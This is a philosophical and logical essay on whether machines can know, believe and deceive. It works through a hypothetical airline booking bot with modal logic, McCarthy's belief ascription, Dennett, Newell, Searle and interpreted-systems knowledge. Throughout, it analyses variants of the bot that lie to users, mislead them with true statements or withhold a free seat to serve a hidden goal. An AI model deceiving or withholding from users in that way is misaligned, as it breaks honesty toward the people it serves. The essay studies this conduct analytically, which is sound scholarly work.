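# Ascribing knowledge and belief to AI agents: can a machine know what it deceives about?

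## What are epistemic operators, and what does it take to lie, deceive or withhold?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces its modern form to philosophers of the 1950s and to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Computer scientists later used it to study systems in which many agents interact. In their work the "agent" is often a processor or a program, and they commonly write "agent a knows p" about it. Definitions of lying and deception use the same kind of statement, since a liar has to believe something other than what he says. Anyone who accuses a program of lying is therefore also claiming something about what it believes, and it is not obvious what such a claim means.

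Suppose a user asks a program that sells airline tickets for a seat. The program reads from its database that a seat is free, but replies that the flight is full. It is natural to say that this booking bot knows about the seat and is hiding it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, asked when it might be legitimate to say that a machine knows a customer wants a reservation to Boston and can supply one, "but it won't". McCarthy's machine only refuses, while the booking bot also sends a false message. Both descriptions depend on the word "knows", which epistemic logic defines precisely.

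### Knowledge in possible worlds

An epistemic operator is a symbol placed before a sentence to form a statement about what an agent knows or believes. Let p be the sentence "a seat is free", b the bot and u the user. Then $K_b p$ means "the bot knows that a seat is free" and $B_b p$ means "the bot believes that a seat is free". Operators can be nested, and they can be combined using ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then". For example, $K_b ¬K_u p$ means "the bot knows that the user does not know that a seat is free".

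The usual way to interpret these formulas goes back to Hintikka. An agent's information rules out some situations, and the agent knows whatever is true in all the others. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) sets this out as a model with three parts: a set of possible worlds, a relation for each agent that links a world to the worlds the agent considers possible there, and a list of the basic sentences true in each world. $K_a φ$ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every world that agent a's relation links it to. B works the same way, with its own relation.

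We can model the booking bot example with two worlds. A seat is free in $w_1$, and the flight is full in $w_2$. The bot has read the database, so its relation links each world only to itself. The user has no information about whether a seat is free, so the user's relation links each world to both. Suppose $w_1$ is the actual world.

- $K_b p$ is true, because $w_1$ is the only world the bot considers possible and p holds there.
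- $K_u p$ is false, because the user also considers $w_2$ possible and p fails there.
- $K_b ¬K_u p$ is true, because the user is ignorant of p in $w_1$, the bot's only open world.

The small model also implies more than these three facts. In $w_1$ the bot knows that there is a seat, and in $w_2$ it knows that there is none. The user considers only these two worlds possible, so the user knows that the bot knows whether there is a seat. That suits a user who turns to the bot for information. Modelling a user who suspects that the bot has no access to the database would require extra worlds, some of which agree about the seat and differ only in what the bot knows.

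### Why knowledge gets S5 and belief gets KD45

Logicians describe the general behaviour of the operators with axioms, and each axiom corresponds to a condition on the relation between worlds. Five of them matter here. (The letter K unfortunately names both an operator and an axiom.)

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | $K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)$ | Agents know the consequences of what they know | None |
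| T | $Kφ → φ$ | Agents know only truths | Every world has a link to itself |
| D | $Bφ → ¬B¬φ$ | Agents never believe both a sentence and its negation | Every world has a link to some world |
| 4 | $Kφ → KKφ$ | Agents who know something know that they know it | If x links to y and y to z, then x links to z |
| 5 | $¬Kφ → K¬Kφ$ | Agents who do not know something know that they do not | If x links to y and to z, then y links to z |

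Axioms K, 4 and 5 have counterparts for belief, with the operator B replacing the operator K. The system S5 consists of axioms K, T and 5, which together imply 4. The system KD45 consists of axioms K, D, 4 and 5 for belief.

The case for S5 comes from reading the relation as "the agent cannot tell these worlds apart". An agent cannot tell a world from itself, and if it cannot tell w from v, it cannot tell v from w. If links from w to v and from v to u also guarantee a link from w to u, the relation is an equivalence relation, whose logic is exactly S5. This reading fits computers well. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of a processor that can read two variables, x and y, but not a third, z. Two states of the system look alike to it exactly when x and y have the same values in both. Having the same values is an equivalence relation, so the S5 axioms hold whatever anyone thinks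 about the processor's mind.

Belief needs a different system because beliefs can be false. Suppose that a seat is free but the bot's database is out of date and lists the flight as full. The actual world is $w_1$, and the bot's belief relation links $w_1$ only to $w_2$. Then $B_b ¬p$ is true at $w_1$ although p is also true there. K cannot express this mistake because, by axiom T, $K_b ¬p$ would imply that the flight really is full. KD45 therefore replaces T with the weaker axiom D, which requires that an agent's beliefs not contradict each other.

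Many authors use S5 and KD45 by convention, but philosophers have objected to several of the axioms. Hintikka himself rejected 5. On his view, a state in which an agent has learned more is possible for the agent who knows less, but not the reverse, so the accessibility relation is not symmetric. Timothy Williamson has argued against 4 for knowledge that comes from slightly inexact observation. Even axiom K is a strong assumption. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that it implies that an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar also knows the weekday of 26 July 5018. They defend S5 as a useful idealisation, and it is probably a fairly harmless one for a program that looks up one entry in a table.

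Combining the two systems creates a less expected problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits to Voorbraak. Most authors want knowledge to imply belief, $Kφ → Bφ$. Suppose an agent believes that it knows φ but does not know it. By axiom 5 it knows that it does not know φ, so it also believes that it does not know φ. It therefore believes a sentence and its negation, which D forbids. So an agent that believes it knows φ does know φ. In this combined logic, the bot with the stale database can be wrong about the flight, but it cannot be wrong in believing that it *knows* the flight is full. If believing something also meant believing that one knows it, belief and knowledge would coincide and no agent could have a false belief. A logic of deception has to represent false belief, so its author has to give up at least one of these principles.

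### What the bot's formulas describe

The concealment in the booking example is a conjunction of the three facts from the two-world model:

$K_b p ∧ ¬K_u p ∧ K_b ¬K_u p$

The bot knows that a seat is free, the user does not, and the bot knows that the user does not. This describes secrecy. *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (Wang, 2026) gives the standard definition of a secret as something that one agent knows and all the others do not. The bot's formula adds only that the bot knows the user does not know.

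The formula does not yet describe deception. All three conjuncts are true before the bot has sent any reply, even if the bot is honest and about to offer the seat. They are true for every entry in the database that no user has asked about. The formula also leaves out the false reply's effect on the user. A user who accepts the reply comes to believe that the flight is full, $B_u ¬p$, whereas $¬K_u p$ was true from the start and stays true. A formula that mentions only the user's lack of knowledge cannot distinguish being mistaken about a fact from being ignorant of it.

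Aldini, Fazio and colleagues (2024), in *The Logical Art of Keeping a True Secret*, find the standard definition too thin even for secrets. In their account agent a keeps φ secret from agent b when

$K_a φ ∧ B_a ¬K_b φ ∧ I_a(φ ∧ ¬K_b φ)$

where $I_a$ means that agent a intends to bring about a state of affairs in which the sentence is true. (In this formula a is the keeper of the secret and b the outsider.) The second part uses belief because the keeper has no direct access to the other's mind. The booking bot is in that position. Add a third world, $w_3$, in which a seat is free and the user has already seen it on another website. The database looks the same in $w_1$ and $w_3$, so the bot cannot tell them apart and $K_b ¬K_u p$ becomes false. The bot can still *believe* that the user does not know, if its belief relation links both worlds to $w_1$ alone. Their logic has no axiom 5, which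 lets it avoid the clash between the two systems as well.

The third part, intention, separates a secret from an omission. An agent may fail to pass on a fact by mistake, or because it assumes the other agent already knows it. To keep φ secret, the agent must also intend φ to stay true. Aldini and colleagues imagine a machine that guards the key to a Bitcoin wallet and keeps the key secret by destroying the wallet, so that there is no longer any fact to reveal. A booking bot could similarly sell a seat to someone else the moment a user asks about it. The user would be left without the information, but few people would call that keeping a secret.

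### Lying, deceiving, withholding and honest error

Grant for the moment that the bot has beliefs and aims. Four versions of it then come apart.

The lying bot finds a free seat in its database and tells the user that the flight is full, intending the user to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. The bot's reply meets this definition even if the user doesn't believe it. Some philosophers drop the intention requirement to cover cases like the guilty witness who denies everything but expects no one to believe it.

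The traditional definition also doesn't require the statement to be false. Suppose a clerk at the airport has just sold the last seat, but the database doesn't show the sale yet. The bot believes that a seat is free, replies that the flight is full, and happens to be right. On the traditional definition, this is a lie. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* offers a simpler formula, on which an agent lies when it utters a sentence that it knows to be untrue. Knowledge implies truth, so the bot cannot know that its true reply is untrue, and the reply is not a lie on this formula. The two definitions give different results because the traditional one uses the belief operator B, while Caminada's uses the knowledge operator K.

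The deceiving bot can mislead the user with a true statement. Suppose it replies that rows 1 to 30 have sold out, which is true, when the free seat is in row 31. It intends the user to conclude that the flight is full, and the user does. To deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, whether by true statements, false ones, gestures or even silence. Unlike a lie, deception has to succeed, so a user who thinks to ask about row 31 has not been deceived. Philosophers disagree about what the deceiver must believe. On the traditional definition, the deceiver knows or believes that the induced belief is false. Thomas Carson has considered a weaker condition, that the deceiver merely does not believe it to be true. That would include a bot that replied "full" without consulting the database, provided that it meant to be believed and a seat was free.

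The withholding bot replies that it cannot discuss availability, intending to keep the user from finding out about the seat. It has not lied, because it has made no statement about the seat, and on the traditional definition there are no lies of omission. Whether it has deceived the user is disputed. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count preventing someone from gaining a true belief as "negative" deception. Their critics answer that the user is merely ignorant and has no false belief. The word "withholding" is more useful if it preserves that distinction. Withholding can easily become deception, though. If the bot lists flights under the heading "all available flights" and omits this one, a user who trusts the heading will conclude that the flight is full.

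In the case of honest error, the database is out of date, so the bot believes the flight is full and says so. The user ends up with the same false belief that the lying bot would have produced. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, gives the everyday example of a cash machine that thinks a customer is short of money "because it doesn't yet know about the deposit I made this morning". Some philosophers would say that such a machine deceives by mistake, but many others reserve "deceive" for intentional acts and say that it misleads.

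The lying bot and the mistaken bot can send the same words to the same user with the same result, and differ only in the state behind the words. Logicians have formalized such distinctions, as Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014) do for lies, bullshit, withholding and half-truths in a logic of belief, intention and communication. But a formula with $K_b$ or $B_b$ takes the bot's state as given. In the two-world model, the bot has no link from $w_1$ to $w_2$ because the story about the database seemed to justify leaving it out. The logic does not settle what in the program makes $K_b p$ true: the entry in the database, the code that reads it, or everything stored inside the program, which computer scientists call its local state. Nor does it settle whether any of these counts as knowledge, or whether, as McCarthy proposed, it is enough that the word conveys the same information about a machine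 as it does about a person.

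## When is it right to say that a machine believes something?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy calls it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He calls it *useful* if it helps someone to understand how the machine works, predict what it will do or repair it. An ascription can be legitimate without being useful. Engineers understand thermostats without mentioning beliefs, for example, but McCarthy thinks it legitimate to ascribe a few beliefs to a thermostat. He expects ascription to be most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, and most useful for those whose structure we know very incompletely. He adds that it is perhaps never logically required, even for people.

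McCarthy also ascribes mental qualities one at a time. He declines to answer the objection that a machine must do something further before it can have any mental quality. One can therefore ask whether the booking bot believes a seat is free without first deciding whether it has a mind.

### Why not just read the program?

McCarthy gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing and could, in principle, predict what it will do by simulating it together with its environment. We cannot read the program's state at a given moment from the listing, and a belief may be the easiest way to express what we can find out about that state. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or need facts about the environment that nobody has. Ascribing beliefs can support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.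 Beliefs may be easier to understand than code. They are probably close to the structure the designer had in mind, so a programmer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief before looking for the lines that caused it. Finally, the difference between two programs may be clearest as a difference in what they believe.

Suppose an airline engineer reports that the bot thinks the flight is full because its seat data stopped updating at noon. From that sentence, a colleague can predict the bot's replies for the rest of the day and knows where to start the repair. McCarthy grants that all six reasons are of this kind, since they concern the limits on what people can observe, calculate and generalise. They are therefore good reasons to talk about a machine's beliefs, but his critics dispute whether they are also reasons to think it has any.

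### A definition that judges other definitions

Let $B(s,p)$ mean that a machine in state $s$ believes the sentence $p$. Such a predicate is easy to write for one machine of known structure. The engineer could stipulate that $B(s, \text{"a seat is free"})$ holds whenever the seat count in the bot's memory is above zero. McCarthy calls this a first-order structural definition, and it works only for the machine it was written for. Someone else could just as easily stipulate that the bot believes it is raining whenever the count is above zero. A general definition would have to cover any machine $M$ in any world $W$, and McCarthy thinks no first-order definition can do this.

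He therefore defines a condition on the predicates themselves. $β(W,M,B)$ is true when $B$ is a good notion of belief for machine $M$ in world $W$. This definition is second-order because it applies to a predicate and not directly to states and sentences. "Good" means that $B$ ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not those beliefs are true. We choose the language of the sentences $p$ for our own convenience, and the machine need not store anything like them. McCarthy's criteria for a good $B$ are deliberately rough:

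- The machine's beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of the others. If the bot believes that the airline has sold 179 of 180 seats, it should believe that one is left. This is much weaker than axiom K, which gives an agent every consequence of what it knows.
- Beliefs change reasonably and not too fast. New ones follow from old ones, or arrive as messages or observations on the input lines.
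- The beliefs are as consistent as possible, although we may sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as we do to people.
- If some of the beliefs express goals ("It would be good if ..."), the machine does what it believes will achieve them. The more of its behaviour this explains, the better.
- Sometimes the machine has beliefs about its own beliefs, for example that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
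- Fewer and more stable beliefs are better, provided that they account for the same outputs and internal changes. A stone, which does nothing, gets none.

The remaining criterion concerns communication, and it matters most for deception. If we can interpret a machine's sentences as assertions, a good $B$ should count the machine as believing what it asserts. McCarthy allows one exception, for a machine to which we also ascribe a goal that requires it to lie. So when the bot replies that the flight is full, the first hypothesis is that it believes so. An observer who thinks otherwise has to ascribe both a contrary belief and a goal that the false reply serves, and the other criteria then apply to the two together. The goal makes the ascription more complex, so it should explain more than that one reply.

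This is also why McCarthy defines belief by a machine's structure and not by its behaviour. One mental quality can stop another from showing. He may think you are thick-headed, he writes, but be too polite to say so. A liar's goal goes further than politeness and produces behaviour that points away from the belief. A definition that read beliefs directly off assertions would make lying impossible. (Functional belief, a later behavioural notion, avoids this by looking at how an agent acts on a proposition as well as at what it says.)

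### What a thermostat believes

McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. The simplest good $B$ gives it three possible beliefs, which are that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. It also has the goal that the room should be OK. Searle, the philosopher who became McCarthy's chief critic on this point, once asked him what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named the same three, according to a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

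McCarthy meant the example partly as a provocation, but he set strict limits on which beliefs he ascribed to the thermostat. It has no opinion on whether the heat is on, on the weather or on who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not believe that it believes the room is too hot. We also need not credit it with the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's. A more complex machine does not necessarily have more beliefs. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, yet McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe any beliefs to it.

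Claims about what a machine believes can be checked, and some are wrong. McCarthy found this vocabulary useful when the upstairs rooms of his own house were too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Both hypotheses were false. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. McCarthy ascribes the trying to the system, but not the knowledge that it had failed, since nothing in the system registered the failure.

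### Three ascriptions for the booking bot

Someone who sees only the bot's reply that the flight is full could explain it equally well in three ways. The bot may believe that a seat is free and say otherwise because that serves a goal, perhaps saving the last seats for members of a loyalty scheme. It may believe that the flight is full and want to inform the user, but be mistaken. Or it may have no belief about the seat, and the reply may be a fixed text like a recorded announcement.

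McCarthy gives a similar example of time-sharing systems, programs that divide one computer among many users. When such a system does not run someone's program, it may believe that the user does not want to run it, has just had a turn, or has used up their quota. An engineer can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little knowledge of the code. Hypotheses about the booking bot's beliefs can be tested in the same way.

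| Test | It believes a seat is free and lies | It believes the flight is full and errs | It has no belief about the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ask it to book the seat | It books the seat | It tells staff that the flight is full | It repeats the fixed text |
| Someone corrects its seat data | It still tells the user that the flight is full | It offers the seat | It repeats the fixed text |
| A loyalty member asks | It offers the seat | It says that the flight is full | It repeats the fixed text |

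The staff request is informative because it gives the bot a reason to act on the belief and no reason to hide it. A bot that books the seat has used information it denied in its reply to the user. But the booking shows only that the information is available somewhere in the program. The customer page might print "full" for every flight, while separate code handles staff requests. Asking as a member tests for this because it changes the bot's supposed reason for concealment but not the seat data.

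McCarthy's account of deliberate action explains why that change matters. He calls an output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This conditional has a definite meaning only within a theory that treats intentions and beliefs as separate components, so that one can vary while the others stay fixed. McCarthy doubts that the world itself usually divides this way, but he thinks it is enough if a good approximate theory does. In the booking bot, the division is easy to find if a programmer has put the rule about members in one place and the seat count in another. The reply is then deliberate in McCarthy's sense, because the bot would tell the truth if the rule were changed.

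Even a bot that passes all these tests may not be lying in the traditional sense, which requires intending the user to *believe* the flight is full. McCarthy observed that the machines people had found useful to build rarely had beliefs about beliefs. Suppose we ascribe to the bot only the belief that a seat is free, the goal of keeping it for a member, and the belief that sending the word "full" ends the request. This accounts for everything in the table without any belief about the user's state of mind, so the criterion of economy favours it. The bot is then turning the user away more than misleading him. We would have evidence that the bot has beliefs about the user's beliefs if it adapted its story to its audience. For instance, if the user mentioned having just seen the seat on another website, it might answer that somebody has bought it since.

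### Dennett's stance and Newell's level

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar position by considering how we predict things. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, describes the three stances he distinguishes. We take a "physical stance" towards the weather when we predict it from the laws of physics, and a "design stance" towards a computer when we predict it from the functions someone built it to perform. We take the "intentional stance" when we treat an organism, or sometimes a machine, as a rational agent whose beliefs bear on its goals. With the booking bot, we would take the physical stance by predicting its behaviour from the charges in its memory chips, the design stance by predicting it from the specification of its reply module, and the intentional stance by predicting it from the claim that the bot knows about the seat and is saving it.

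Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasts two views of what it means to say that something has a belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a particular virus, an objective internal fact that observers may guess at. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, and the answer depends on the questioner's interests. Dennett tries to keep something of each. Whether the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour is an objective matter, and a system whose behaviour it does reliably predict is a believer. But the pattern in that behaviour is visible only to someone who takes the stance. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, takes him to hold that the correctness of such an interpretation is not completely determinate.

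McCarthy thought Dennett's reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines were very similar to his own, but he wanted criteria for ascribing particular beliefs to particular machines. He also suspected that Dennett ascribed beliefs too generously. In McCarthy's view, the chess programs of the 1970s had beliefs about the position on the board but almost none about chess in general, which was why they played badly.

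The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli. We can explain all these actions by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it, while no single chemical explanation covers exactly that range of behaviour. Bennett's "unity condition" allows us to ascribe belief only when doing so unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple mechanism covers everything it does. A booking bot also fails if its every denial comes from a single line of code. A bot would be a better candidate for belief if it used unrelated routines to protect the seat, denying it in chat, dropping it from search results and delaying emails about it.

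McCarthy partly answers this by noting that different thermostats measure and represent temperature in different ways, but the same three beliefs can be ascribed to all of them. Similarly, one booking bot may store a seat count and another may subtract tickets sold from capacity, but "it believes a seat is free" describes both.

This independence from mechanism is central to Allen Newell's theory. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981) proposes that computer systems have a level of description above that of programs and symbols. At this level an agent has goals, actions and a body of knowledge, and it obeys one law, the principle of rationality: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is whatever we can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle. Such knowledge need not be true, so it is closer to the logicians'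 operator B than to K. It is also distinct from any data structure that encodes it, so a digit 1 in a column headed "seats" is neither necessary nor sufficient for the bot to know about the seat. Whether the bot knows depends on whether its choices make sense as those of an agent with this information and these goals.

### Searle's objection

In all three accounts, an observer's success in explaining a machine can settle what it believes. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejects this. He argues that if the study of the mind is to be a science, the difference between mental and non-mental systems must lie in the systems themselves. If it depended only on the observer, anyone could treat people as non-mental and hurricanes as mental. Searle uses McCarthy's thermostat to show where this leads. He starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, which is a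 counterexample to any theory that implies otherwise. A theory that implies most of the machines in a room have beliefs also can't explain what distinguishes minds from livers and light switches, which is what a theory of mind is supposed to do.

Searle acknowledges that he is asserting, not arguing, that thermostats have no beliefs. He does argue, using the Chinese room, that running a program is not enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer running the same rules would not understand Chinese either, since it would have nothing the man lacks. He thinks we speak metaphorically when we say that a door "knows" when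 to open, because we build tools for our own purposes and talk as if the purposes were theirs.

In the case of the booking bot, the objection is that the 1 in the seat column stands for a free seat only to the people who designed and use the database. On this view, the bot itself contains nothing about seats that could contradict its reply, so if anyone lied to the user, it was the airline.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never claimed that all machinery has beliefs. Telephones and light switches have none, he argued, because ascribing beliefs to them is not the best way to express what anyone knows about them. Thermostats sometimes qualify. If you tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child can work out what will happen to the furnace. McCarthy compared including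 thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody needs a number system to count collections that small, but a theory of number that left them out would be worse. On Searle's Chinese room, he answered that two processes share one body, like Jekyll and Hyde. He argued that the process the man carries out may understand Chinese even though the man does not, so Searle was wrong to infer that the process doesn't understand it either.

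According to Colin Allen's *Intentionality* (1995), Dennett agrees with Searle that a computer's states are about things only derivatively, but holds that the same is true of people's mental states, which derive their content from the body's role as a survival machine for its genes. If so, neither the bot nor its user has underived meaning, and this lack cannot show that the bot has no beliefs without also showing that the user has none.

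Searle also claimed that the symbols in the room could equally well stand for chess moves or stock-market predictions, and that such readings were unlimited. McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, answered that cryptography refutes this. Suppose someone reads the Chinese character for "dog" as "IBM" and finds meanings for the other characters that turn the first sentence into a market forecast. The next time the character appears, it must mean "IBM" again, alongside other characters whose meanings the first sentence has already restricted. Before long, no consistent reading is left. One can always invent a language in which the conversation is a forecast, but describing that language would take about as much text as the conversation.

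This reply answers the hurricane example, because most ascriptions fail to fit and an observer therefore cannot ascribe whatever he likes. It is weaker against the rest of Searle's case, since a coded letter has only one solution and still believes nothing. McCarthy responded that we need not say the system "really has" its beliefs, but that we have no better basis for ascribing beliefs to each other. Searle had already considered this argument, and answered that he was asking what we attribute to others when we say they have beliefs, not how we know that they have them. The tests in the table cannot settle this disagreement, because Searle could accept every result and describe the bot as behaving *as if* it believed that a seat was free.

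### How often would two good ascriptions disagree?

McCarthy's position depends on his unproved claim that, for systems of practical interest, there will probably be no radically different ascriptions that are equally good. He argued that if there were, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we ascribe to our acquaintances. In 1989 he wrote that a substantially different ascription was about as likely to account for the behaviour as all the air molecules in a room were to collect at one end. Dennett takes a similar line in a passage collected in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013). He writes that someone who finds one solution to a puzzle has nearly always found the only one, though special cases with two solutions show that this need not be so.

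The analogy with ciphers shows what we don't know about ascribing beliefs. A simple substitution cipher in English has 26! possible keys, or about $2^{88}$. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits of information, but English text carries only about one bit per letter, so each letter of a cryptogram eliminates about 3.7 bits' worth of keys. Dividing 88 by 3.7 gives about 24 letters, close to McCarthy's figure of 20, after which one solution normally remains. For beliefs, nobody knows how many ascriptions are in competition or how many of them a typical piece of behaviour eliminates. In any case, the booking bot's single reply is like a very short cryptogram, which is why three ascriptions fit it.

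Observing more of a bot's behaviour rules out the wilder interpretations of its beliefs. For example, we could say that an honest airline bot believes a flight is full whenever its database lists a free seat, and that it wants to mislead. This fits every reply it gives to users, but it means the bot draws the wrong conclusion from every correct entry it reads, which violates the criterion that beliefs should follow from observations. It also means that when staff ask for a booking, the bot sells a seat it believes does not exist. Explaining this requires another strange goal, and cancellations will require one more, so the interpretation fails on economy.

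A faulty bot is harder to classify. Suppose a programmer reversed a comparison in the customer page, so that it reports "full" when there are seats and "available" when there are none, while the staff page works correctly. The bot would pass the staff-booking test for lying. But ascribing a goal of lying would not help explain its behaviour, because offering seats on full flights serves no purpose that we have any other reason to ascribe to it. One could say that the bot has inconsistent beliefs, as McCarthy permits, or that its replies to customers are not assertions. McCarthy's criteria do not clearly favour either description, but the bot is not lying under either.

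Small differences between ascriptions are the hardest to eliminate. For example, we could say the bot believes that a seat is free, or that it believes the airline's records list a seat as free. As long as the records are the bot's only source, both ascriptions predict the same behaviour, and McCarthy would hardly call them radically different. Yet on the second, the reply that the flight is full need not contradict anything the bot believes about the aircraft. Under McCarthy's rule for single beliefs, a machine believes $p$ only if every reasonably good $B$ assigns it that belief, so if both ascriptions are reasonably good, the bot does not count as believing that a seat is free. We would have grounds to prefer the first ascription if the bot also received passenger counts from the gate and revised its records when the two disagreed. For the simpler bot, a definition of information-based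 knowledge avoids the choice, because it depends only on which facts hold whenever the program is in its present local state.

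## Does a program know whatever its internal state guarantees?

Researchers in distributed computing and robotics arrived at this definition in the mid-1980s. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) imagine a machine made of components in an environment. Each component has a local state, which is all the information inside it. The global state consists of the local states of all the components and the state of the environment. A component knows a fact if the fact is true in every global state of the system in which that component has the same local state.

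Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, puts this in a formula. Let $l_i(g)$ be the local state of component i in global state g. Then

$K_i φ$ is true at g exactly when φ is true at every global state g′ with $l_i(g′) = l_i(g)$.

Under the information-based definition of knowledge, a booking bot with a 1 in its seat column knows that a seat is free if the system never puts the bot in that state while the flight is full. The bot does not have to understand the 1 or use it.

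### Stored sentences or reliable states

*Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* describes the usual view among AI researchers at the time, that a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of some formal language, or encodes other sentences from which it follows. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties*, instead define knowledge by the correlation between the machine's state and its environment's state, so no component needs to store a formula. They apply the definition to digital circuits, starting from single gates and delays, and treat each part as an agent.

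Each approach ascribes knowledge in some cases where the other does not. Suppose a programmer typed the sentence "Flight 12 has a free seat" into the bot's memory a year ago and nobody has touched it since. On the older view, the bot knows that there is a free seat, at least if there is one. On the correlational view it does not, since the sentence would be there whether or not the flight was full. Suppose instead that an electrician wires a lamp to the reservation system so that it lights up exactly when a seat is free. On the correlational view, the lamp knows about the seat when it is lit, but on the older view it does not, because it stores no sentences.

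The correlational view also partly answers Searle's complaint that the 1 in the seat column stands for a seat only to the people who use the database. Whether the 1 occurs only when a seat is free does not depend on how anyone reads it. But the rings in a trunk also correlate with the age of the tree, and few people would say that the tree knows how old it is. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, do not claim that theirs is the only correct meaning of "know". They think that for some applications it may be better to say that a processor knows only what appears in a designated part of its storage.

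### Runs, and why S5 follows

In the definition, "every global state of the system" means every global state that occurs at some time in some possible run. A run is a complete description of one way the system could develop over time, giving the global state at each moment. Fagin and colleagues, like Halpern and Moses, identify a system with the set of its possible runs. The links between worlds here come from a description of how the system works, whereas in the two-world model of the booking bot they came from a story about what the bot had read.

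Sergot shows this with a standard problem about unreliable communication. A sender transmits a bit over a line that may lose messages but never corrupts them. The sender repeats the transmission until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until the bit arrives and then sends acknowledgements forever. Before an acknowledgement gets through, the sender's local state is the same whether or not the receiver has the bit, so the sender does not know whether the receiver has it. An acknowledgement puts the sender in a local state that occurs only when the receiver has the bit, so the sender then knows that the receiver knows the bit's value. The receiver's local state does not change at that moment, so the receiver never knows that the sender knows this. Engineers reason this way informally when they say that a sender can discard a packet once it "knows" that the packet has arrived.

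Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so the logic of information-based knowledge is S5. We can also check the axioms directly:

- T holds because the actual global state is one of those in which the component has its present local state. Whatever is true in all of them is true in the actual one.
- K holds because if φ and φ → ψ are both true in all of these states, then so is ψ.
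- 4 and 5 hold because a component's knowledge depends only on its local state. If it knows φ in one global state, it knows φ in every other global state with the same local state, so it knows that it knows. The same reasoning applies if it does not know φ.

The philosophical objections to S5 are much weaker when knowledge means whatever an agent's internal state guarantees. Axiom K, for instance, then requires only that an agent have information that determines the weekday of a distant date, not that it work out the answer. Fagin and colleagues accept that the axioms are controversial for human knowledge but say they are uncontroversial for this notion.

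### Four states of the booking system

The bot has one of two policies. An honest bot reports what its database lists, and a denying bot replies "full" regardless. The flight either has a free seat or does not. We assume for now that the database is always right, that the bot's local state includes its policy and the database entry, and that the user learns only the reply. As before, p is the sentence "a seat is free".

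| Global state | Bot's local state | Reply | The bot knows | The user knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, free | honest, 1 | "free" | p | p |
| Honest, full | honest, 0 | "full" | ¬p | neither p nor ¬p |
| Denying, free | denying, 1 | "full" | p | neither p nor ¬p |
| Denying, full | denying, 0 | "full" | ¬p | neither p nor ¬p |

In the state "denying, free", the bot knows everything that is true, including p, because no other global state gives it the same local state. The user has heard "full", which he would also have heard in "honest, full" and "denying, full", so he can rule out only "honest, free". Since p is true in one of the remaining three states and false in the other two, he knows neither p nor its negation. The bot also knows that the user does not know p, so all three parts of the concealment formula, $K_b p ∧ ¬K_u p ∧ K_b ¬K_u p$, are true.

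A user who asks an honest bot about a full flight receives a true answer from a reliable source, but he doesn't know that the flight is full either, because a denying bot would have sent the same reply.

He does learn from the reply that *if* the bot is honest, the flight is full, because in each of the three states he cannot rule out, either the bot is denying or the flight is full. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) gives a similar rule for systems whose components may fail in arbitrary ways. A component that receives the message φ can infer only that, if the sender is working correctly, the sender believes φ.

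### How the user comes to believe a falsehood

Most users who hear "full" will believe it. The four-state model cannot express this belief, because knowledge is never false and the model does not rank the user's three remaining states by likelihood.

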